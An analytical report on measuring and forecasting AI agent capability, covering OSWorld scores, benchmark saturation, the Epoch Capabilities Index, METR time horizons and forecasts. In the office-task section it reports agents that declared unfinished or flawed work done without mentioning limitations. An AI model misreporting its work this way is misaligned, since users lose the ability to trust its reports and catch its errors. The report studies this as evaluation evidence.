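| Benchmark | Best at launch | Human baseline | Agents passed it | Best later score |
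|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 14.4% (July 2023) | 78% | – | – |
| GAIA | 15% (November 2023) | 92% | By June 2026 | 93.4% (June 2026) |
| OSWorld | 12.2% (April 2024) | 72% | December 2025 | 90.2% (July 2026) |
| tau-bench | 61.2% retail, 35.2% airline (June 2024) | – | – | – |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% (June 2026) | – | – | 41.7% (September 2026) |

The later GAIA score has a margin of error of about three points, so the agent is level with people but not clearly ahead of them. The agent also combined several models. Princeton HAL lists a best GAIA score of 64.9% for single models from 2025, on the public questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high effort scored 64.2% in HAL's generalist harness and 35.8% in another. A curve from this model to 93.4% could therefore show a rise of 29 or 58 points, depending on the harness.

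WebArena and tau-bench have no later entries partly because developers have moved on to other tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 still had a section on WebArena, but neither OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes either benchmark. When a score history ends this way, the last score may be well below what current agents could achieve.

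### OSWorld from 12% to 90%

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists the results that OSWorld's makers have verified since they repaired the benchmark in July 2025, with each system's step limit and tools. Together with the launch result, it gives this history:

| Date | Score | System | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 12.2% | Best agent at launch | Original tasks, 15 steps |
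| August 2025 | 60.8% | CoACT-1 | Code allowed, 150 steps |
| December 2025 | 72.6% | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Code allowed, 100 steps, ten attempts per task |
| February 2026 | 74.5% | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | Code allowed, 100 steps |
| April 2026 | 80.4% | Holo3-35B-A3B | No code tool, 100 steps |
| July 2026 | 90.2% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Code allowed, 100 steps |
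| August 2026 | 86.0% | Claude Fable 5 | No code tool, 100 steps |

The date when agents passed the human baseline of 72.4% depends on how many attempts and which tools they are allowed. Agent S3 passed it in December 2025, but with ten attempts at each task. With one attempt, Opus 4.5 in the same harness scored 66.0%. HIPPO Agent was the first verified system to pass the baseline in a single attempt, in February 2026, and the first to do so without a separate tool for running code came in April.

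### OSWorld 2.0 scores above 70% are partial credit

When OSWorld 2.0 launched in June 2026, the best score was 20.6%, counting only tasks completed in full. By September developers were reporting scores above 70%, but these all included partial credit. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists both measures where they are available.

| System | Complete success | Partial credit | Who ran the test |
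|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's makers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, its developer |
| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular, its developer and a co-author of the benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI, on tasks that work offline |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, on tasks with extra repairs |

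Complete success has about doubled since June, and partial credit has risen by 23 points. Epoch AI plots complete success, while Steel.dev ranks systems by partial credit, so combining their figures could mistakenly show a much steeper rise, from 20.6% to 77.9%. The choice of measure also affects rankings. Sai is six points ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 on partial credit but completes fewer tasks.

A model can have several scores on the same measure. Claude Opus 5 has partial scores of 68.3% from Snorkel AI, 70.2% on the offline tasks, 70.6% from Anthropic's launch tests, and 75.4% from Anthropic's later run on repaired tasks. This seven-point range is wider than Fable 5.1's 2.5-point lead over Opus 5 under identical conditions.

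### Why scores rise

Scores can rise because of better models, better harnesses, larger budgets, repaired tasks or training aimed at the test. To measure the effect of one cause, testers have to hold the others constant.

The effect of budget is easy to isolate on OSWorld because some models ran with several step limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The best agent in 2024 had only 15 steps, so about 20 of the 51 points between its score and Sonnet 4.5's best came from the larger budget. More steps don't always help, since Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with 100 steps than with 50.

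On longer tasks, the budget can decide the ranking. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives these partial scores:

| Model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |

GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 26 points at the lowest limit and is level with it at the highest. This is partly because GPT-5.5 could take several actions per step, while Opus 4.7 took one in these runs. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, allowing Opus 4.7 several actions per step raised its complete success rate from 13.9% to 18.2%, with almost no change in partial credit.

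Testers can measure the effect of a harness by running the same model in two different ones. On OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on its own and 81.5% in a harness from the company Pointer, both with 100 steps. Opus 4.5 scored between 66.0% and 76.3% in different harnesses, so the best score can rise by ten points without a new model. But Pointer's harness also lets the model run code, which changes what the test measures. Epoch AI estimates that agents can complete about 15% of OSWorld tasks using only a terminal, and that in another 30% of tasks they can replace much of the clicking with scripts.

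Testers can see the effect of repaired tasks by rerunning an old model. Claude Fable 5 had a published partial score of 66.1% on OSWorld 2.0, and Fable 5.1 scored 77.9%, which is 11.8 points higher. Anthropic also ran Fable 5 on the newer, repaired tasks, where it scored 72.9%. About 6.8 points of the difference therefore came from changes to the test or its settings, and 5.0 points came from the newer model.

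Better models account for most of the recent rise in OSWorld scores. With 100 steps, one attempt and no code tool, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6% in July 2025, Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% in October, Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in March 2026 and Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August. OSWorld's makers continued to edit some tasks during this period, but the 50-point rise is far too large for those edits to explain.

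These results can't show how much of the models' improvement came from training aimed at the benchmark. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) attributes the success of leading models mainly to training on extensive recordings of people using computers. Such training may produce real skill, a narrow fit to OSWorld's applications, or both. Holo3, a specialised model, scored eight points more than Sonnet 4.6 under similar conditions, but that result fits either explanation. A better test would use new tasks that people find as hard as OSWorld's, in applications the developers didn't train on. OSWorld 2.0 isn't such a test because its tasks are much longer as well as new.

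### How to tell whether a benchmark is saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the benchmark's maximum. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, because scores may still spread out again as models improve. Human performance isn't part of the definition, since two models can both outperform people and still differ from each other.

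They measure the first condition with an index between 0 and 1:

index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error of the gap)²)

The index is normally based on the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models. If the gap is small compared with the likely error, the index is close to 1, which indicates saturation. The researchers applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks and found saturation in nearly half, more often in older ones. Benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation better. Keeping the test data private made little difference, but the evidence for this is weak because only four of the benchmarks were private.

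By default, the formula uses the square root of the number of tasks so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the comparison. The two versions of OSWorld show that this choice matters a great deal. The index here compares the first and third systems, an alternative the researchers also tested.

| | OSWorld, August 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three best scores | 90.2%, 86.0%, 83.6% | 20.6%, 18.2%, 13.0% |
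| Index with the square root | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Index with the full number of tasks | 0.001 | 0.10 |

OSWorld 2.0 at launch looks more saturated than the original at 90% if the index uses the square root of the number of tasks, but neither looks saturated if it uses the full number. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories, though the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

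The second condition needs separate evidence. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the maximum, so the leading model always counts as being at the maximum. Finding out how much room is left requires auditing the tasks.

The highest attainable score is often below 100% because some graders reject correct work. In one OSWorld task, Epoch AI calculated an answer of 25.27, but the grader's answer was 24.93. In another, the user asks for a rental car from the 10th to the 11th, but the grader also requires noon as the time on both days. In a third, Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether "align the first textbox" referred to the box or the text inside it. About 8% of OSWorld tasks are meant to be impossible, and an agent that found an unexpected way to do one would be marked as failing. XLANG Lab found that one of these tasks, customising a program's background,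 could be done with an extension.

Faulty tasks can also accept bad work. In one, the agent must zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, but it passes even if it shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% zoom. If 10% of tasks are faulty, as Epoch AI estimates, and all of them reject correct work, a perfect agent scores 90%. If half of the faulty tasks accept anything and the rest reject correct work, it scores 95%. The leading OSWorld score of 90.2% could be at the maximum or about five points below it, and later repairs may have raised the maximum.

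OSWorld is nearly saturated for choosing between leading models, but it can still separate them from weaker ones. R&D World (2026) lists June 2026 scores for four Anthropic models, two of which share the same weights, and all four lie between 83.4% and 85.4%. With 361 tasks, the margin of error on the gap between two such scores is about five points, unless testers compare the results task by task. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%, just far enough behind the best of them to count as different.

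The final step is to read the remaining failures. If most come from faulty tasks, the benchmark needs repair. If most come from tasks that require one unusual skill, the last few points mainly measure that skill. Occasional failures on tasks that the agent normally completes point to a reliability problem, which repeated attempts can measure.

### Artificial Analysis's office tasks

In December 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* that it had tried to build a new benchmark and found it saturated before release. The benchmark has 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent gets a short brief and some files, and works only from screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, so it can't read the document's text directly. A program then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

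GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% at maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. The firm tried making tasks harder until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and expanding the parts that had caused failures. None of these methods produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use.

Two tasks that require following a drawn line account for most of the credit the leading models lost, and all of the credit Opus lost. Opus scored 98% overall, so it must have lost roughly half the credit on those two tasks. The top four models scored between 99.5% and 100% on the other 50 tasks, so their order depends almost entirely on how well they follow a line.

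Misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. Five of the seven lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. For four models, between 29% and 54% of the lost points came from items they got wrong in every attempt, so retrying wouldn't have recovered those points.

These results support the claim that leading agents can operate office software through a browser, but they don't show that users can skip checking the work. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 ended with the agent reporting the work as done without mentioning any limitations. The tasks are also much easier than the workflows in OSWorld 2.0, where the best reported rate of complete success is 41.7%.

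Cost separated the models far better than the score did. Opus and Terra both scored 98%, but an attempt cost $2.90 with Opus and $0.17 with Terra, a 17-fold difference. When the firm replaced the browser with tools for running code, the top models scored two to three points higher, and the cost per attempt fell to $0.94 for Opus and about $0.09 for Terra. A company with ordinary office files would do better to let the agent edit them with code and keep the browser for programs the agent can't access any other way.

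### Replacing or extending a saturated benchmark

OSWorld 2.0 uses longer tasks to leave agents more room to improve, but running all 108 once with Opus 4.8 cost about $7,800 at launch. Longer tasks may not keep a benchmark useful for long, either. The best complete-success score doubled in just over two months, though repairs to the benchmark account for some of the gain.

Benchmark makers can instead keep the tasks and require an agent to succeed every time. Anthropic's results on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks in office, shopping and data applications, show that this doesn't always separate models. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1 completed between 77.8% and 80.6% of tasks per attempt, and each completed 73.1% on all three attempts. Fable 5.1 always succeeded on 79 tasks, sometimes on nine and never on 20. Most of its failures came from the 20 tasks it never completed, some of which may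 have faulty graders, so requiring repeated success adds little information.

Requiring an answer to meet every criterion on a long rubric lowers scores much further. On a legal benchmark from Harvey, Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria overall, but met all of a task's criteria on only 19.1% of tasks. This rule also magnifies the effect of grading mistakes. The median task has 56 criteria. If the grader had an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly rejecting correct work on each one, a perfect answer would fail 24% of the time, so the highest score an agent could expect would be about 76%.

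Some benchmarks use scores with no fixed maximum. GDPval-AA, for example, converts pairwise comparisons of models' work into an Elo rating for each model, as in chess. Fable 5.1 had 1853 points, Opus 5 had 1824 and Fable 5 had 1723. Under the usual Elo formula, Fable 5.1 should win about 54% of comparisons with Opus 5 and 68% with Fable 5. These ratings can keep rising as long as judges prefer newer models' work, but they only show quality relative to other models.

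New tasks of the same kind protect against leaked answers, but they won't separate models that can all do that kind of work, the problem Artificial Analysis ran into. Rerunning older models, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Opus 5, also costs money. At Opus 4.8's launch cost, running one older model five times on OSWorld 2.0 would come to about $39,000.

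## Using scores to forecast capability

The best score on OSWorld, a benchmark for desktop agents, rose from 12.2% in April 2024 to 60.8% in August 2025, or about three points a month. A straight-line forecast from those two scores gives 94% for July 2026 and an impossible 109% for December 2026.

A logistic curve avoids impossible scores because it flattens as it approaches 100%. It assumes that progress multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by the same factor each month. A logistic curve through the same two scores gives 89% for July 2026, when the best verified score was 90.2%. Some of that accuracy is luck, because the curve doesn't account for the higher step limit in 2025 or for faulty tasks.

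Such a forecast can be accurate and still be of little use. The same curve gives 95% for December 2026 and 99% for December 2027, but an employer cannot tell from either figure whether agents will be able to run a month-long project by then. Once a benchmark is saturated, a much better agent gets nearly the same score, so forecasters want a scale with no maximum. Epoch AI builds one by linking many benchmarks together, and METR builds one from the time people need for each task.

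### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory to give each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty in the same units and a slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve, so a benchmark with a steep slope saturates quickly.

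An invented example shows how this links models that have no benchmark in common. Both benchmarks in the example have a slope of 0.22, so a ten-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by nine.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25% | Not tested | 130 |
| Model B | 75% | 25% | 140 |
| Model C | Not tested | 75% | 150 |

On the easy benchmark, the odds rise ninefold from model A (1:3) to model B (3:1), so B is ten points above A. The hard benchmark shows the same ninefold increase from B to C, which puts C ten points above B and 20 above A. The difficulties are 135 for the easy benchmark and 145 for the hard one. The formula also predicts the scores missing from the table. A should score about 4% on the hard benchmark, and C about 96% on the easy one.

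Model A's value of 130 is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. It estimates all abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, so new results can shift the scores of older models. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

The index still depends on unsaturated benchmarks. In the example, going from 50% to 51% on the easy benchmark raises a model's estimated ability by 0.2 points, whereas going from 98% to 99% raises it by 3.2. Near the maximum, a few grading errors could look like months of progress. The index also reflects any scores inflated by training aimed at particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of this training. If so, those models are further behind than their scores suggest.

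Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Before that, the best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. The trend since September 2024 gives about 166 for September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166.

This was a real test of the trend, but an easy one, because the forecast extended only three months past the last record-setting model in the data and its 90% prediction interval was nine points wide, equivalent to about eight months of progress. For 1 January 2027, the trend line gives 170, with an interval from 166 to 176.

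Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to drawing such lines at all. Lewis argues that judging whether AI progress is speeding up or stalling requires a scale on which one point always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature, and that no measure of AI has this property. Epoch AI holds that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its scale. But this depends on the logistic formula. A differently shaped curve would space the models differently and could turn a straight trend into a curved one.

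Lewis is right that the index alone can't show whether capability is accelerating, but forecasters can still use it if it has a stable relationship with something people care about. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling about every 4.3 months.

### How METR reads off a time horizon

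METR ties difficulty to human working time, which is easier to interpret than an abstract score. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure for the 228 tasks METR used until this autumn:

1. Software engineers attempt each task while METR times them, usually about four attempts per task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average in which one very slow attempt counts for less.
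2. Each model attempts the same tasks, usually several times, with the same instructions and an automatic scoring program.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80%.

The fitted curve has two numbers to estimate for each model, a and b:

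ln(odds of success) = a − b × log₂(human minutes)

GPT-5 is a convenient example because both of its horizons are known. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives them as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, while at 80% the odds are 4 and their logarithm is 1.39. The longer horizon is 2.45 doublings above the shorter one, so b is 1.39 ÷ 2.45, or about 0.56, and a is about 4.0. These values give GPT-5's expected success at any length:

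| Human time | Expected success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 27% |

In the first row, the model's horizon falls from more than two hours at 50% reliability to half a minute at 99%. The 99% figure is little better than a guess. METR (2026) warned in January that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would score at most 98% and have a 99% horizon of zero.

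The 50% horizon measures how long a task takes a person, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. The agent may need much more or less time than the person. At that task length, a model nearly always completes many tasks and nearly always fails many others, rather than having an even chance at each. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, the attempts all had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts at the fitted success rates would have agreed in about 60%.

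### Horizons outside software

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its tasks were mostly software work, such as writing a function or training a classifier, so these horizons don't directly measure how well agents book travel or prepare accounts.

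In July 2025, METR reanalysed existing benchmarks to compare time horizons in other fields, publishing the results in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*. Models had horizons of roughly one to three hours on programming, science questions and competition maths. On computer use, represented by OSWorld and WebArena, horizons were about 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. In some fields, the time people need for a task also poorly predicted whether models would succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found a low correlation for questions about videos, and that a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

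OSWorld 2.0 is a better test of long horizons than the original OSWorld, whose two-minute tasks were too short to show one. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks shorter than 45 minutes, so its 50% horizon on this kind of work was well under 45 minutes in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. OSWorld 2.0's strict scoring explains some of this gap, but a horizon measured on software tasks still isn't a safe guide to office work done through a screen.

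### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, and the original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new version in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work.

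The exponential trend has continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10), compared with a little over threefold at the original paper's seven-month doubling time.

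Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement and give no quick signal of success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the article, this is because reinforcement learning, which has driven gains in coding and maths, is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

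The evaluation-design result would mean more with a human comparison, since many of a researcher's first ideas for a test are probably not useful either. The philosophy task includes a human comparison, so it is better evidence of a weakness in the models. Sayash Kapoor, who helped build the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

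### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

METR fits a logistic curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by letting the relationship bend. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, they found it close to straight overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for models than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's, especially for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

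This changes how to read the chart's history more than its overall direction. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, the plot was almost identical to METR's chart. So the steady rise is real on METR's tasks, but some of the horizons in minutes are inaccurate. Leading models passed the flat stretch long ago, but nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks that take weeks. METR's new tasks will need the same check.

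The human times themselves are also uncertain. METR averages only successful attempts, and for 29% of the 228 tasks it had no usable human times and relied on an expert's value. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, published on 29 November, carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation:

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals for horizons widen by 14% |
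| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Any variation tested | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

The doubling time depends on the ratio between horizons, so it would stay the same if every human time were too short by the same factor. Every horizon would be too short by that factor too, and the line on the chart would keep its slope. The 2.3-fold error moves a predicted date by only about four months, because it equals 1.2 doublings of 3.6 months each.

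ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible bias that would affect the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, the times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. METR would have to release more data to settle this.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the opposite criticism, that METR demands too much of models. People also fail long tasks, so requiring a fixed 50% or 80% success rate could make a model look worse than the people it is meant to match. The post compares models with METR's human success rates and suggests that models would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR has given those rates little weight because it thinks the participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks, which seems a good reason for caution.

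### Too few long tasks

Time-horizon estimates are least certain for long tasks, where forecasters need them most. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Two months later, in a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) still called the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. No task took longer than 30 hours, and the results depended heavily on which kinds of work happened to be common at a given task length.

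*How to game the METR plot* reports that only six of METR's tasks took between two and four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, and suggests that a developer could lengthen its model's time horizon by training on such contests. With so few tasks, a model's measured horizon can change by hours for reasons that have little to do with its general ability.

Critics have also questioned the statistics. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* claims in its title that 80% horizons are an order of magnitude off. METR's March note found that reasonable modelling choices generally keep the estimates inside its published confidence intervals, but describes those intervals as very wide. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current rate.

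The longer tasks in the November update can address only part of this criticism, because timing several engineers for weeks on each task will be expensive for METR, and an expert's guess at the time is a weaker measure.

### Work that a program can grade

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who use the chart to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR's older tasks all came with an automatic scoring program. Developers can also train models most easily on this kind of work, so the tasks may exaggerate both how capable agents are and how fast they improve. Epoch AI's April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* also cautions that the three measures on which it found faster progress concentrate on programming and maths, so the acceleration may not be general.

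*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Converting Epoch's index into METR-style time horizons gives 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of 1 September 2026. According to Naam, this is 133 times the horizon OpenAI measured on its own staff's work and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

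Part of this gap comes from the conversion, not from METR's measurements. If Astra's 50% horizon is a 40-hour work week, and its 80% horizon is shorter by the same factor as GPT-5's, the 80% horizon is about 7 hours. That is about 36 times OpenAI's internal figure, close to the ratio of 33 that Naam gives for the same models.

Naam also considers the objection that some internal tasks are impossible. If 15% of requests at every length failed for reasons no agent could fix, such as a missing permission, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, raising the required success rate from 80% to 94% makes the horizon five and a half times shorter. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of a 33-fold gap, but probably not all of it.

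For forecasts, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so agents would reach a given time horizon on real work about 18 months after reaching it on METR's chart. However, Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the chart can't be used to predict when agents will reach a given horizon on real work. Four months is a short period, though, and staff probably give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

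### How earlier forecasts turned out

Two kinds of forecast from 2025 are now easy to check. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published that April, predicted scores on particular benchmarks, and forum users in *tdko's Shortform* compared it with results as they came in. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), written in August, revisits an argument for very fast progress that had once seemed reasonably compelling. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made the best-documented forecast for 2026.

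| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified | 85% by the end of August 2025 | About 75% |
| *AI 2027*, OSWorld | 65% by mid-2025 | 60.8% in August 2025 |
| *AI 2027*, 80% horizon | About 4 hours by the end of 2025 | 25 minutes in August 2025 |
| Fast scenario, 50% horizon | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Cotra, 50% horizon | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours for a September 2026 model |

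The OSWorld forecast is the only one in the table for a general agent benchmark, and it was close to correct. The best verified agent had scored above 65% by December, although it made ten attempts at each task. But forecasting the last year of an old benchmark is easier than forecasting a new one such as OSWorld 2.0.

Cotra made the January forecast when Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours and gave a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

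Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, didn't take that number literally, because the test was nearly saturated. But of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. So in March, Cotra raised the end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours.

The January forecast was too low. A September model reached Cotra's 80th percentile with three months of the year left. The March guess may be slightly too high, because at one doubling every 3.6 months, going from 40 to 100 hours would take until about February 2027. But METR has changed its tasks since both forecasts, so neither comparison is exact.

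The fast scenarios for 2025 were too high because they expected a jump in progress that didn't happen, while Cotra's forecast was too low because it relied mostly on the long-run average. Extrapolating the recent rate would have been more accurate in both years. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time for that year at 135 days, compared with 210 days historically. Starting from Opus 4.5's five hours, a 135-day doubling time gives 39 hours for the end of 2026, which is still too low but much closer. A handful of forecasts about one chart can't establish a general rule, and this method would have failed if progress had stalled.

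### Turning a trend into a date

A forecaster has to add assumptions to turn a trend line into a date when AI will be able to do something. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does the calculation by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' time horizons and extending it to 8 hours (a workday), 40 hours (a work week), 167 hours (a work month) and 2,000 hours (a work year). It then repeats the fit 10,000 times on random selections of the same models to get a range of dates. The paper warns that this range leaves out the uncertainty in METR's tasks, and that the dates are "not a forecast of product replacement".

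The next table uses a simpler version of this method. It starts from a 40-hour horizon in mid-September 2026 and applies either the current doubling time or the original one. The 80% columns show the 50% horizon divided by 5.5, assuming the ratio between the two is the same as it was for GPT-5.

| Doubling time | Work month at 50% | Work month at 80% | Work year at 50% | Work year at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
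| 3.6 months | April 2027 | January 2028 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 7 months | November 2027 | May 2029 | December 2029 | June 2031 |

The most obvious assumption is the growth rate, and the choice of rate shifts by 19 months the forecast date when agents will complete, with 50% success, tasks that take a person a work year. The forecast also depends on which models are in the data. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it lacks the capacity to measure every release promptly and skips some altogether.

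A forecast also depends on how reliable the agent is assumed to need to be, which can matter as much as the growth rate. A company that lets an agent pay suppliers without supervision needs a success rate far above 80%, so none of the dates in the table apply to that use.

It's also unclear what a year-long horizon would mean. In a January note, METR points out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes months requires collaboration. Cotra argues that long projects are often collections of shorter ones. A team can divide a month of programming into parts, for example, though it can't split up the debugging of one failing test. If all long projects could be divided this way, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could contribute to projects of any size, with other agents planning and assigning the work. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a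 six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

Forecasters who expect fast change and those who don't mostly agree that horizons on gradable software tasks have grown exponentially, but they disagree about what follows for other work. Sceptics such as Naam point to the short horizons measured inside companies. Results on METR's judgement tasks support the sceptics, as does Hong's finding that the top two models on Epoch's index still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. Those who expect fast change can reply that agents don't need to be good at everything, because being good at software and AI research is enough to speed up the development of better agents.

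That reply adds the assumption of a feedback loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: more capable AI does more research work, more research work increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The second link is the most doubtful, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and extra labour can't replace it indefinitely. Davidson thinks a roughly twofold speed-up has already ruled out the strongest version of this objection, but computing power could still become a bottleneck later.

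Forecasts are very sensitive to assumptions about such a loop. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 36 months in total, after which the horizon would be infinite. If each took 20% less time, this would happen in 18 months. An infinite horizon could describe a system that can do any task a person can, since it would have no longest task. But a few noisy data points aren't enough to tell a 10% reduction from a 20% one, or from none.

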